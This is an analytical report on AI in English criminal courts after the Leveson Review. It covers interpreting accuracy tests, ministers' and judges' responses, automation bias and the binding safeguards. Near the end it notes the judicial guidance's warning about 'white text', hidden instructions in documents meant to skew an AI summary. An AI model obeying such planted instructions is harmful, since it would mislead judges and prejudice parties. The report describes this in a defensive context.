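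Judges have already begun using AI for transcription. Lord Justice Birss, the lead judge for AI, has described an in-house tool that judges are working on with HMCTS and the Ministry of Justice, according to Sargeant. She counted 45 AI tools in use or development across civil, family and administrative justice, but found public evaluations of only a small minority. For transcription, the most useful figures to publish would be error rates by accent and courtroom, because a tool that works well in a quiet modern room may do much worse in an echoing old one.

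### Notes for a pre-sentence report

If the burglar is awaiting sentence, a probation officer may interview him for a pre-sentence report. Software could record the conversation and draft the officer's notes, which would be one way to follow Leveson's recommendation on technology for these reports.

Notes can mislead in ways that a full transcript cannot, because the software selects what to keep. The burglar might say, "I've stopped drinking. Well, apart from weekends." A note that he has stopped drinking would use his own words but make him look less likely to reoffend than he is, while a note that he still drinks could make him look more likely to. When Tompkinson gives students the same recording to summarise, each writes a different summary. Haworth also pointed out that a written record loses the speaker's demeanour, which may matter when an officer is judging whether remorse is genuine.

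The officer can correct the notes while she still remembers the conversation, but the judge has only her report. A pilot of these tools should therefore compare the notes with the recordings as well as measure the time saved. Time savings also matter because Leveson wants the authorities to monitor delays in these reports.

### Where the figures of 80%, 57% and 6% come from

Interpreting is harder to automate than transcription. The software has to recognise the words, translate them and then usually speak the translation, and a mistake at one step affects the next.

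In *Reviewing the Leveson Review Part II*, Shaun Yates uses the review's own sources to argue that Leveson is too optimistic. He reports that these sources put the accuracy of current AI translation at 80% for Spanish, 57% for Vietnamese and as little as 6% for some other languages. He is surprised that Leveson cited this evidence and still predicted that AI might soon surpass human interpreters.

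The first two figures exactly match results from the Orange County Superior Court in California, which was testing written translation. The court had trained a custom version of Microsoft's Azure translator on legal glossaries and court forms and notices. It used the system mainly for educational materials and video scripts, and certified translators checked the output. A court official presented the results at a webinar, which the Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI-Assisted Translation in the Courts* dates to 21 May 2025.

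*AI in court translation* (Runyon, 2025) reports that 80% of the Spanish translations were usable as they stood, 17% needed minor corrections and 3% had major errors. For Vietnamese, the figures were 57%, 39% and 4%, so most of the Vietnamese translations that weren't usable as they stood needed only minor corrections. But translating a leaflet is much easier than interpreting a hearing, where people may interrupt each other, and a translator can correct a leaflet before the public sees it.

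The court has since tested a better system. *Court Application for Translation (CAT)* (Sanchez and Howard, 2025), a presentation by two senior court officials, compares Azure with a large language model. A certified translator scored their Spanish translations from 1 to 5 without knowing which system had produced them. The language model averaged 3.75 and Azure 2.80. The figures Yates quotes therefore understate how well AI could translate even in 2025, at least for written Spanish.

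The 6% is harder to trace. It may come from *Machine Translation* (Spulak, 2025), a guide for American courts. The National Center for State Courts' *Navigating AI in court translation*, which covers the same webinar, offers the guide for download. Spulak cites a 2021 study of Google Translate on hospital discharge instructions, which found accuracy of 94% for Spanish and 55% for Armenian, the lowest of the six languages. She warns that even "a six percent inaccuracy rate" could be dangerous. Someone may have mistaken this error rate for an accuracy rate, but this is only a guess. Another study may have found 6% accuracy for a language that its system could barely handle. Until someone identifies the source, the figure is too uncertain to support an argument either way.

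### Tests on speech

The results for speech are more relevant to Leveson's proposal. In 2025, the World Health Organization tested AI interpreting in its six official languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. It chose recordings from its 2024 assembly that included strong accents, numbers and cultural references. Staff and interpreting teachers rated each sentence or two of the output as good, poor or unacceptable. The average score was 46%, against a pass mark of 75%, and the software sometimes lagged 32 seconds behind the speaker.

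Braun and Singureanu (2026), in *AI, technology and the spoken word*, describe that test and one of their own, which is much closer to a hearing in an English criminal court. They staged mock hearings in English and Romanian at the University of Surrey, with opening speeches, cross-examination and closing speeches. They gave the software 400 legal terms and the names in the case. They deducted a quarter of a point for each minor error, half a point for a standard one and a full point for a serious one. The accuracy score is 100 minus the points lost per 100 words.

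| What the software interpreted | Accuracy | Points lost through omissions, per 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| English into Romanian, while the speaker talked | 93.6% | 0.18 |
| English into Romanian, after the speaker paused | 91.1% | 3.77 |
| Romanian into English, after the speaker paused | 87.6% | 7.55 |

A separate study, using the same scoring method, found that professional conference interpreters were about 98% accurate. The software therefore lost roughly three to seven times as many points as the interpreters did, though this comparison is rough because the interpreters worked on different material.

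Some of the errors would have been obvious in court, such as the nonsense the software produced when a lawyer asked how the witness came to have a bag. Others would have been easy to miss. The software changed a question about what a police officer said or did when the witness woke up to "When did you wake up?", and the court would have taken the witness's answer as a reply to the original question. It also garbled the presumption of innocence, making the defendant innocent until the evidence "pleases you".

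It did worst from Romanian into English, the direction the court would depend on when a Romanian-speaking defendant gave evidence. The jury might never hear large parts of that evidence, which is a strong reason for Leveson to keep AI interpreting out of trials.

Any pilot will need human assessors, because automatic scores can miss changes in meaning. When a lawyer told the witness, "You may read it," the software's Romanian meant "Maybe you read it." COMET, an automatic scoring program, gave this translation a 92. A supplier could truthfully advertise a high score for a system that made such errors. The court cannot rely on complaints to reveal them either. Braun and Singureanu note that users may not detect errors and may judge the interpreting by how fluent it sounds.

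Leveson could still turn out to be right about the future. *Interpreting without intelligence* (2025) argues that AI may approach human performance in the short to medium term and sometimes surpass it. Orange County's experience with the language model also shows how quickly a better system can replace an old one. But Lord Burnett, then Lord Chief Justice, had already suggested in June 2018 that high-quality simultaneous translation would be available "within a very few years", as he recalled in Parallel Parliament's *Interpreting Services in the Courts (Public Services Committee Report) Debate* (2025). Nearly eight years later, the system in the Surrey test could not reliably interpret a simple question. The courts don't need to predict the timing, since they can wait until a system passes a realistic test.

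### The languages with no interpreter

A system would have to pass that test separately in each language. Software often performs worst in the languages for which interpreters are hardest to find. According to evidence published by UK Parliament, companies have less commercial reason to train systems on less-used languages, and less material to train them with. Dialects and accents add to the difficulty. The Romanian results are therefore weak evidence of how well the software would interpret for a speaker of a rarer language.

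In a Lords debate in March 2025, one speaker, drawing on advice from the Chartered Institute of Linguists, said AI works fairly well for German and the main Romance languages, less well for Arabic and other languages with many dialects, and can be "nearly useless" for many Asian and African languages (Parallel Parliament, *Crown Court Criminal Case Backlog Debate*, 2025). The institute represents linguists, who have an interest in the answer. But the hospital study that Spulak cites also found large differences between languages, though the technology has improved since 2021.

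Courts sometimes lack an interpreter even for a common language because they need one at short notice. The Ministry of Justice's *Interpreting services in the courts* (2025) proposed a second supplier to fill such bookings. If the police arrest a Spanish speaker overnight and no interpreter can get to court in the morning, software might be a reasonable stopgap for a short hearing. A defendant whose language the software handles poorly would probably be better off waiting a day. Leveson's recommendation does not distinguish between these cases. A list of approved languages would be a simple improvement, provided the courts based it on tests of the software on speech.

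### Broken microphones and missing interpreters

Yates also objects that courts which struggle with microphones are badly placed to adopt complex AI. *Reviewing the Leveson Review Part II* notes that Leveson acknowledged the courts' poor acoustics and unreliable sound equipment. Baroness Levitt, a justice minister and former judge, has called the audiovisual equipment "clunky". According to Slator's *Interpreting and language services in the courts Public Services Committee report*, she also said that remote interpreting could double the length of some hearings.

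Poor audio is a bigger problem for software than for an interpreter sitting beside the defendant, who can hear the judge without a microphone and ask for a sentence again if someone coughs. Software may translate whatever fragment it received. Video links matter here because Leveson wants most preliminary hearings to take place partly or wholly by video. A witness told Parliament that links between courts and prisons still don't handle simultaneous interpreting well. Interpreters have to talk over people or fit their translation into brief pauses, and information gets lost. The courts will have to install a separate audio channel if AI interpreting needs one.

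The best reply to Yates is that a missing interpreter stops a hearing, as a broken microphone does. Counsel reports more than 12,000 unfilled requests for interpreters in 2023 and 618 ineffective trials linked to the problem. It is unfair to compare AI only with a good interpreter when the alternative may be no hearing.

Yates's objection still affects what the courts should do first. Slator's *UK Lords Find 'Disconnect' between Government, LSPs, Interpreters in Long Awaited Report* says the Lords committee that examined court interpreting recommended "exemplar courts" to try out new audiovisual equipment and AI support for interpreters, and a funded plan for making court technology capable of running AI interpreting tools. Starting in a few courts with reliable sound would show whether the software works, because its mistakes wouldn't be confused with problems caused by poor microphones.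 Better sound would also help human interpreters, even if the AI failed.

### Why the exclusion for trials matters

The 618 ineffective trials are a good argument for AI interpreting in general, but a poor one for Leveson's proposal, because he would exclude AI from trials. A trial with no interpreter would still have to be postponed. The benefit would come from preliminary hearings, where an adjournment is usually less disruptive because there is no jury and few witnesses attend. If the courts relaxed the exclusion so that more trials could go ahead, they would be using the software where the Surrey results were worst.

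They would probably come under pressure to do so. In Orange County, the court planned to try its written translation system in one courtroom from mid-September 2025, for a single type of report in child protection cases. But facing what Sanchez and Howard call an "interpreter crisis", it introduced the system on 21 August for all reports in all its child protection courtrooms. A judge in England with a jury waiting and no interpreter would face similar pressure, and Leveson's wording on unavailable interpreters gives her some room to yield to it.

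Preliminary hearings are a more sensible place to start, because the defendant mostly listens and the software did best when interpreting simultaneously from English. But Spulak warns that someone who receives the wrong date for the next hearing could miss it and be arrested, and she advises courts never to use machine translation in hearings. At a plea hearing, the defendant also has to understand the charge and how much a guilty plea would reduce his sentence, and his reply could decide the case even if it is only one or two words.

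If the defendant pleads guilty, the ban on AI interpreting at sentencing would force a judge who could otherwise have sentenced him that day to adjourn until a human interpreter was available. AI would then have avoided only part of the delay. The second hearing would at least give the court a chance to check the first. If the court had recorded both the original speech and the AI's version, the interpreter could go through the plea with the defendant before the judge passed sentence.

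## What have ministers and judges done with the recommendations?

Ministers had plans for AI in the courts before Leveson finished his review. The Ministry of Justice published its *AI Action Plan for Justice* at the end of July 2025, three weeks after Part I and six months before Part II. The plan covers prisons and probation as well as courts. It promised AI assistants for staff, transcription for probation officers and better scheduling, and it already included the principle that AI should support human judgement, not replace it. It also backed predictive models, for instance to estimate the risk of violence in prison, a kind of tool that Leveson later warned against.

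Other agencies had started too. Police forces could buy automated redaction tools from 2024, and the CPS announced its Copilot contract in May 2025. The listing pilots at Preston and Isleworth had begun within 20 days of Part II, so work on the tool must have started well before Leveson recommended one. He was therefore endorsing work already under way on staff assistants and scheduling. His own contribution is clearer in his specific proposals, such as AI interpreting when no interpreter is available and AI transcripts for appeals from magistrates' courts. He also gave ministers a numbered list of recommendations that they had to answer in public.

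### The first answers, in February 2026

The Criminal Bar Association, which represents barristers, welcomed the findings in its *CBA Response to Sir Brian Leveson’s Review (Part 2)* (2026), dated the day of publication. It expected to support "most if not all of the recommendations", but said some details would need careful thought, such as those on disclosure and AI. Part II runs to 728 pages, so this could hardly be more than a first impression.

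Lammy gave Parliament an interim response on 24 February. He answered only a few of the recommendations. The only AI recommendations he discussed were the two on scheduling, 94 and 95. He said the government was "exploring" how AI could help, and that the new tool could ease the burden on judges if the pilots succeeded.

He was firmer about changes that need no AI. He agreed to recommendation 109, for more staff to keep cases moving, and said these staff would work in every Crown Court and have some powers delegated by judges. He supported holding many more hearings by video. He promised a body to oversee the problem of prisoners arriving late at court, and agreed that prison vans should be able to use bus lanes, as they already can in Manchester, Bristol, Salford and Nottingham. He also said that under the reformed system every magistrates' court would have audio recording, which AI transcripts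 for appeals depend on.

The same statement included over £50 million to digitise the county courts, over £20 million for a new system for the High Court, and £1.5 million a year for three years for companies developing legal technology. None of this was for AI in the criminal courts, and Lammy gave no price for the listing tool.

### AI assistants for Crown Court judges

Lammy's next announcement, at London Tech Week in June 2026, was more ambitious. He promised AI legal assistants for the Crown Court, according to Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week* (2026). The assistants would help judges prepare criminal cases. Scottish Legal News' *England* describes a pilot in which AI would analyse case material, carry out legal research and identify cases ready for trial. The government had yet to develop the assistants, as the headline of So's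 *UK Government to develop artificial intelligence legal assistants* (2026) indicates.

Suppose a judge is preparing for the burglary trial. An AI assistant could compare the neighbour's statement with the description of the CCTV, find appeal rulings on witnesses who saw a suspect only briefly, and note that the prosecution has not yet served the phone records. The judge could confirm in a minute that the phone records are missing, and she could look up the rulings to make sure they exist. Checking the comparison would take longer, because she would have to read the statement and watch the footage herself.

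In July, under recommendation 86, ministers mentioned a pilot that is also meant to support judges' decisions. It may be the trial Lammy announced in June or a separate one.

Lammy also said the wider rollout of AI would cut delays and save "thousands of days" of Ministry of Justice staff time, according to Civil Service World's *Lammy* (2026). That may be a small saving for a ministry that, with its agencies, employs tens of thousands of people. Five thousand days, for example, is about what 23 full-time staff work in a year. Saving staff time also does not give the Crown Court more sitting days unless judges, courtrooms and lawyers are available for them.

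### Why the judges answered only 33 recommendations

The judges published their response on 17 July 2026. They answered 33 of Leveson's 180 recommendations by number. Only one of those, recommendation 92 on the listing framework, leads directly to an AI tool. None of the numbered answers covers AI for charging, disclosure, transcription or interpreting.

By constitutional convention, judges do not comment on policy proposals, which are for ministers, the agencies and Parliament, so they answered only the recommendations that concerned the Lady Chief Justice's own responsibilities. These include the training, guidance and deployment of judges and the allocation of work within the courts. In the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Response to recommendations for the judiciary*, Baroness Carr, the Lady Chief Justice, said that criminal justice policies are "a matter for Government and Parliament".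 The convention also helps to protect trust in the courts. If she had publicly supported limiting jury trials, a defendant who later challenged the new law could reasonably have doubted that he would get an impartial hearing.

The judges' silence on most of the AI proposals therefore doesn't show whether they support or oppose them. The CPS and ministers decide whether prosecutors should have a tool that finds gaps in a file, while judges decide how far to rely on a forecast when they list a trial. It is less clear who should decide about the AI legal assistants, because ministers are promoting them and judges would use them. The judges did not mention the assistants by name, although they published their response five weeks after Lammy's announcement.

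Their comments on AI are in an annex on the Criminal Courts Improvement Group, in which the Senior Presiding Judge brings together the main criminal justice agencies. One of its six working groups deals with AI. The working group's members have told each other which AI tools they use or plan to use, and have collected their existing rules and guidance. They have agreed that people must make the decisions and that AI needs strong guardrails, transparency requirements and strict rules on confidentiality and data. This is useful groundwork, but the achievements listed in the annex don't include a working AI tool. The working group is still helping to develop and test tools.

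The group on pre-sentence reports has got further. The Probation Service has developed a single digital template for written reports and a tool for allocating them, and both are still being refined. The annex does not describe either as AI. Leveson's recommendation to use "technology" for these reports may require only simple tools like these.

Judges disagreed with Leveson on some matters within their own remit. He wanted Crown Court judges to tell defendants in advance what sentence they would get for pleading guilty, even if the defence had not asked. The judges thought this might pressure innocent people to plead guilty. He also wanted a pilot that delayed the plea hearing to give the two sides time to talk first. The judges had "not seen any reliable evidence" that this would produce more guilty pleas. They were also not persuaded that longer court hours would reduce the backlog. If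 they expect the same standard of evidence for AI, HMCTS will have to show them results from its pilots.

The judges backed several recommendations on training, including training on scientific evidence, only if the Judicial College, which trains judges, gets enough money. In her foreword, Carr called sustained underinvestment the most significant cause of the delays. She welcomed the removal of the cap on Crown Court sitting days "this year", although Lammy had promised to remove it for 2026/27 "and beyond".

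### Hearings by video

Judges have moved fastest on remote hearings, where they could act without waiting for ministers or new software. On 6 July 2026, the day the listing framework came out, Carr issued new guidance on when people should normally attend by video (a "live link"). The judge can decide otherwise in any case where justice requires it.

| Hearing | What Leveson recommended | What the judges' guidance says |
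|---|---|---|
| First hearing in a magistrates' court, defendant in custody | Test partly remote hearings as the default | The defendant and lawyers may normally attend by video if the police station has the facilities |
| Plea and trial preparation hearing | No remote default | No remote default |
| Other preliminary hearings in the Crown Court | Partly remote by default | A defendant in custody and the lawyers may normally attend by video |
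| Trial | In person, with police and professional witnesses on video by default | In person, with those witnesses and experts normally on video if their evidence is minor or unlikely to face serious challenge |
| Sentencing, defendant in custody | By video unless a victim's statement will be delivered in court | By video if the judge is satisfied that this is in the interests of justice |

The judges were more cautious than Leveson about trials. In the burglary case, an officer who only collected the CCTV footage could give evidence from his police station, but an officer who says the suspect confessed in the car should come to court if the suspect denies it, because the jury has to decide which of them to believe. For sentencing, the judges added factors that Leveson's recommendation leaves out, such as how serious the sentence might be and whether the victim or family members are attending.

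In October, ministers put £17.4 million into piloting "virtual remand hearings" in at least four police force areas. A defendant in custody would attend the first hearing from the police station, so nobody would have to drive them to court and perhaps on to prison. Some places already do this, and the judges hope to learn from the pilot what has stopped others, such as a shortage of staff or equipment.

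Ministers say in the Ministry of Justice's *Technology to bolster justice for victims as government responds to Leveson* (2026) that early predictions suggest these video hearings could help reduce the criminal court backlog. The hearings may well save magistrates' courts time and spare defendants a long wait in a van. Their effect on the Crown Court backlog is likely to be less direct, because a case that starts by video still needs a judge and a courtroom for its trial.

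These pilots could also overlap with Leveson's plan to allow AI interpreting at preliminary hearings. A suspect who speaks little English might follow his first hearing through both a video link and a translation program. An evaluation of the pilots would need to assess these cases separately, because a poor connection could make the translation worse without anyone at court noticing.

### The full response, on 12 October 2026

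The government responded to all 180 recommendations on 12 October, by which time Alex Norris was Lord Chancellor. It accepted the "overwhelming majority", fully or in principle. The Ministry of Justice, the Home Office and the Attorney General issued the response jointly, which is important for AI because the police and CPS would use many of the tools.

Ministers accepted "multiple" recommendations on AI, as Hilborne (2026) reports in *Government to work with profession in reshaping criminal law market*. They agreed that AI should help the police process evidence, improve CPS decision-making, help the courts with translation and transcription, and make systems easier for staff to use.

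Accepting these broad aims leaves much of the detail undecided. "Translation" could mean using AI to translate a leaflet that a translator then checks, or using it instead of an interpreter at a live hearing. Improving CPS decision-making could mean finding a missing document, as recommendation 80 proposes, or rating the strength of the evidence, which would be much more controversial.

The table combines this with what ministers said in February, June and July. "Announced" means ministers have accepted the idea or promised a trial.

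| Use of AI | Ministers' answer | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Redacting text for the police | Supported in July | In use in most forces |
| Transcription | Accepted in October | Some use by judges; announced for appeals from magistrates' courts |
| Listing (94 and 95) | "Exploring" in February | Pilots at two Crown Courts |
| Summaries of first-hearing papers (86) | Accepted in July | Pilot |
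| Summaries for disclosure schedules (84) | Accepted with modifications in July | Announced, with the aim of reaching every police force in 2027 |
| Helping prosecutors make decisions | Accepted in October | Announced |
| Translation | Accepted in October | Announced |
| Legal assistants for Crown Court judges | Ministers' own plan, from June | Announced; possibly part of the pilot under recommendation 86 |

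Redaction software is the most widely adopted use of AI, although Leveson wanted to make it unnecessary at the charging stage. His most contentious idea, using AI for interpreting, has been accepted but has not visibly progressed since.

Ministers were more guarded about legal aid recommendations that would clearly need money. According to Hilborne, they agreed "in principle" to pay half the cost of certain training for duty solicitors, subject to more evidence and the next spending review. They gave a similar answer on grants for trainee criminal solicitors. They rejected a recommendation on lawyers' fees for cases that magistrates send to the Crown Court for sentence.

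With the response, the ministry announced the £17.4 million for virtual remand hearings and up to £5 million for case coordinators in every Crown Court. Neither sum is for AI, which the press release does not mention. Ministers also promised "millions" for new technology in the courts but did not say how they would divide it, so some could pay for AI. The clearest price for any of the AI tools is still that of the CPS's planned Copilot contract, which predates both parts of Leveson's review.

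The case coordinators show how ministers proceed when they are confident in an idea. Ministers had already piloted the role by February 2026, when Lammy agreed to extend it to every Crown Court, and they announced the funding eight months later. No AI recommendation for the courts has yet gone through all of these steps in public, but on 4 October Sackman said AI support for listing was among the measures that would make the courts more efficient.

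### Juries and the Courts and Tribunals Bill

Leveson proposed a Bench Division, in which a judge and two magistrates would replace the jury in less serious Crown Court cases. Ministers went further and proposed a judge sitting alone. They put this in the Courts and Tribunals Bill, along with other changes to the criminal courts. It was the government's most disputed reform, and Norris dropped it eight days before the full response.

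Norris said he had "heard the strength of feeling" about judge-alone trials. In the Ministry of Justice's *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026), he argued that giving them up would let the government start its other changes sooner. The Irish Times' *Britain scraps heavily criticised plans to curb jury trials after backlash* (2026) reports that the backlog reached a record of nearly 81,000 cases in June. Almost a third had been waiting for a year or longer. Family Law's *Bar Council hails government decision to scrap jury trial plans* reports that the Bar Council, which represents barristers, welcomed the decision to give up judge-alone trials.

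This is a large change from February, when Lammy told Parliament that backlogs would keep rising even with record funding and no cap on sitting days, and that faster justice required structural reform as well as investment and greater efficiency. Ministers have now abandoned the main structural reform inside the Crown Court but kept others that move work out of it.

The Bill would still take away a defendant's right to insist on a Crown Court trial for an either-way offence such as burglary. If magistrates kept the case, the defendant would have no jury. According to JUSTICE, a law reform charity that opposes restricting jury trials, magistrates could keep more cases than now because the Bill would let ministers raise their maximum sentence from 12 months to 18 or 24. Judges would also sit without a jury in long and technical fraud cases. Ministers justified this by citing the personal and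 financial burden on jurors, according to Law360's *Gov't Keeps Judge-Only Trials For Complex Fraud Cases*.

Magistrates' courts may struggle with the extra work. The judges noted in July that these courts already have "considerable case backlogs". Scottish Legal News' *Westminster’s Justice Committee welcomes defeat of juryless trials* reports that Parliament's Justice Committee welcomed the decision on juries but warned ministers that they must show their plan to expand the magistrates' courts can be delivered and meets demand. The two most prominent AI projects, the listing tool and the legal assistants, are both for the Crown Court. If the Bill moves a lot of work to magistrates, ministers may have aimed these tools at the wrong courts.

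The decision largely removes the problem of the listing tool having to forecast trials without juries from the records of jury trials, but the problem remains for the fraud cases.

The Bill returned to the Commons in October, and ministers said they would amend it to remove the limits on jury trials. It then went to the House of Lords. JUSTICE briefed peers in November for the committee stage, which had its second day on the 16th, and later that month for the report stage, when the whole House can debate amendments. After the report stage, the Bill still needs a third reading, the agreement of both Houses to the final text and Royal Assent.

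Most of the AI plans don't depend on the Bill. The police, the CPS and HMCTS can buy and test software without a new Act, and the changes to disclosure will mostly come through codes and guidelines. The exception is AI transcription for appeals, because the Bill would end the automatic right to a complete rehearing in the Crown Court. If peers removed that change, the courts would have much less use for the transcripts.

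## Does human judgement remain in control when AI prepares the material?

Ministers, judges and the criminal justice agencies have all adopted some version of Leveson's rule that AI should assist and people should decide. The rule requires a person to make the decision but doesn't specify how much of the case they must read first, so a prosecutor who has read only an AI summary of a burglary file can still truthfully say that she made the charging decision herself.

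### Who reads what

The safest arrangement is for a person to read everything first and then use AI as a check. New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026) reports an example that Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, gave in April 2026. A judge writes a judgment, then AI suggests how to anonymise it, and the judge can accept or ignore each suggestion. Birss has also used Copilot to look for inconsistencies in his own draft judgments, according to Sargeant. If the tool misses an inconsistency, he has still read the case and written the judgment himself.

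A person can instead read only what AI has selected or summarised. Many of Leveson's proposals for police and prosecutors could work this way, and ministers have already accepted that some unused material will go unread. Judges have begun using AI summaries too. Sargeant reports that in September 2025 a tax tribunal judge became the first judge in England and Wales to acknowledge in a published decision having used Copilot. The judge used it to summarise the parties' documents but did all the evaluation without it. Judges give up little control by using summaries if they also read the documents, but otherwise the summaries determine which facts they evaluate.

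At worst, a person approves AI output without looking at the source. Nobody recommends this, but it happens. The R Street Institute's *Due Processing* reports that two American federal judges, in Mississippi and New Jersey, had to withdraw rulings after litigants pointed out made-up quotations and allegations that nobody had made. Both rulings were issued in a judge's name, so formally a human had made the decision.

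Much of the time saved comes from not reading. Suppose the burglary file takes an hour to read and its summary takes five minutes. A prosecutor who reads both spends 65 minutes, and she saves 55 minutes only if she reads the summary instead of the file. A ministry that expects large savings from summaries is therefore relying on people to read less. AI can also save her time in other ways, such as drafting letters or finding a passage she half remembers.

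### The man who locked the door

Suppose the neighbour's statement is three pages long. On the second page, she says the man came out with a television, put it down, locked the front door with a key and walked off. The AI summary reads, "Neighbour saw a man in a dark jacket leave the house carrying a television." The summary is accurate, but it leaves out the key. Burglars don't usually have one, and this suspect says the owner told him to let himself in.

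A prosecutor who reads only the summary has an eyewitness and a missing television, and charges the suspect. She has applied the right legal test to the evidence in front of her, but the summary leaves out the suspect's key. If she had read the whole statement, she would probably have noticed the key and asked the police where he got it. The case might have ended there if the owner admitted lending it to him. If AI had also drafted the charging decision and she had approved it without reading anything else, she might not have weighed the evidence at all.

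The official record would look the same each time, with her name, the date and the charge, so an auditor checking that a human had made the decision would find nothing wrong. But when she read only the summary, the software had already treated the key as unimportant, and she didn't know there was a choice to make about it.

The defence would probably find the key eventually, because the prosecution has to serve the full statement if it relies on the neighbour's evidence. By then the suspect might have spent months on bail or in prison. If the missing fact were in the unused material instead, his lawyer might see only another summary.

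A police officer writing the summary by hand could also leave out the key. But officers vary in what they leave out, while a tool that every force uses could leave out the same kind of fact everywhere. An officer can also explain why she thought the key didn't matter.

AI's omissions are harder to catch than its inventions. In an article, the Indian law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas calls the hallucinated precedent "the easy failure" because someone can look for the case and find that it doesn't exist. But a lawyer can check every citation and still not learn that an inconvenient authority is missing.

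AI may also give too much weight to the side that writes better. The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026) describes an experiment, using real appeal cases from several countries including England and Wales, in which the quality of the legal arguments "significantly influenced" leading AI models that were supporting a decision. Good arguments should influence a judge, but if the prosecution sends twelve polished pages and an overworked defence solicitor sends two paragraphs, the material an AI assistant prepares for the judge might reflect the lawyers' resources as much as the evidence.

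### Do people notice when AI is wrong?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily. The most reassuring evidence about judges comes from research on risk scores. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews this research. In the first randomised field trial, covering 1,891 cases, judges who received a score followed its recommendation 70% of the time. Their decisions were not significantly better or worse than those of judges without one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign that judges used the scores as a shortcut, and in one study the scores' influence declined over time.

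These results are only weak evidence about AI summaries. A judge who thinks a score is too high can point to something she knows about the defendant, but if her knowledge comes from an AI summary, she has much less basis for disagreeing with it.

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested something closer to Leveson's proposals. They worked with the Los Angeles Superior Court on debt claims that the defendant had not answered. Court staff must check each claim against a list of legal requirements, such as whether the creditor sued in time. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each 12 cases to review, with up to ten minutes per case. The students did half of the reviews with an AI assistant that indicated whether each requirement was met and linked its answer to quotations from the court papers.

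Students with the assistant were 25.9% faster and 6.0% more accurate than those without it. Averaged over the seven requirements, the students alone were right about 88% of the time, the AI alone 93%, and the two together 94%. Students using the assistant caught most of the AI's mistakes, but on a few points they accepted a wrong recommendation where unaided students had got the answer right. Human checking helped, but most of the improvement came from the AI.

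This is good evidence for tools that answer a specific question and show where the answer came from. Recommendation 80 could work like that if the tool had a list of what a burglary file should contain. The evidence is weaker for general summaries, because a link to the neighbour's sentence about the jacket would not lead the prosecutor to the one about the key.

Two experiments compared summaries with the original text. Shostak, Wintz and Petkovsek (2026), in *Law or Flaw*, gave criminal justice undergraduates either an extract from a court decision or an AI summary of it, then asked both groups the same questions. Those given the summary could not answer fully or correctly. The experiment shows what readers lose by relying on a summary, but it doesn't show that AI caused the loss, because any summary leaves out detail and no group read one written by a person.

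In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) tested an alternative with 206 law students. Some received AI summaries of legal complaints, while others received the complaints with the passages AI had highlighted as important. Worledge and colleagues report that highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. The CPS should try highlighting before it relies on summaries, because a prosecutor skimming the neighbour's statement could still notice the key even if the software had highlighted only the jacket.

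In a randomised trial with law students, *AI-Powered Lawyering* found that a tool that draws on legal sources and a model that reasons before answering each significantly improved the quality of legal work. Older models had not done so in earlier research.

Training judges to use AI may reduce over-reliance on it. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges in 118 courts to receive an AI assistant with training on how to use it, the assistant with only general training, or general training alone. The AI training made judges more likely to use the assistant but reduced the share of tasks they inappropriately delegated to AI, according to Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026). Ash still wanted technical safeguards as well as efforts to "encourage the judges not to rely on it too much".

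### Lawyers who cited cases that didn't exist

Lawyers have already submitted AI output to English courts without checking it. In one High Court case in 2025, 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist, according to LexisNexis' *AI literacy is the new standard. Are you meeting it?*. The claimant's solicitor had not read them. The court considered the case together with another, Ayinde, in which a barrister had cited five non-existent cases. It formally warned the profession and referred lawyers in both cases to their regulators.

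The problem continued after the warning. In Cork v Smith in 2026, the judge criticised a "cavalier attitude" to accuracy and stressed that lawyers who use AI must still do proper research and check it, according to the UK Human Rights Blog (2026). Careless lawyers can face serious consequences even if they did not mean to mislead.

Warning people about AI's errors seems to have only a limited effect on whether they check its work. Scientific American describes an experiment in which researchers at Boston University told students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex maths. The warning made students more likely to check its summaries but had no significant effect on how often they checked its maths. Some students blamed the time limit, which the researchers had set to imitate a real deadline. Prosecutors and judges also work to deadlines, so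 telling them to be careful is unlikely to be enough.

These were not criminal trials, and the errors were unusually easy to catch because the other side had a reason to look up each cited case and could do so in a public database. But when a prosecutor decides whether to charge the burglary suspect, the suspect's lawyer has not yet seen the neighbour's statement and cannot point out that the summary doesn't mention the key.

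### Which safeguards are binding?

The strictest rule on reading applies to judges, who "must always read the underlying documents", according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025). The guidance, issued that October and still current, also covers magistrates, legal advisers and support staff. It accepts AI for summarising text if someone takes care over accuracy, but advises against using it for legal research that the user cannot verify. It also warns of "white text", instructions hidden in a document that a computer can read but a person can't see. Someone could use these to make an AI summary more favourable to their side.

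On 9 October 2026, Birss added the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), which promises a "cautious but positive" approach. Scottish Legal News reports that AI must not decide the outcome of a case or replace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have no access to the web. A steering group will assess each new tool before judges use it.

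Judges must also ensure that every AI output they use has been "reviewed, verified and approved", according to the statement quoted in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026). Properly verifying a summary means comparing it with the source. If judges follow both documents, summaries will save them little reading, and the AI legal assistants that ministers have promised will have to save time in other ways. The judiciary's pilots have tested how much human checking the tools need, and publishing the results would help show whether the requirement is realistic.

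These rules do not cover police officers and prosecutors, although they see the case first and may decide whether it reaches a judge. In 2026 the Criminal Courts Improvement Group agreed principles on human decisions, guardrails, transparency and data that do cover them. The group's members include the police, the CPS and the heads of the barristers' and solicitors' professional bodies, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Criminal Court Improvement Group (CCIG)*, and Mr Justice Johnson chairs its working group on AI. But the Judiciary of England and Wales published these principles in a single sentence, with no rule on what a person must read.

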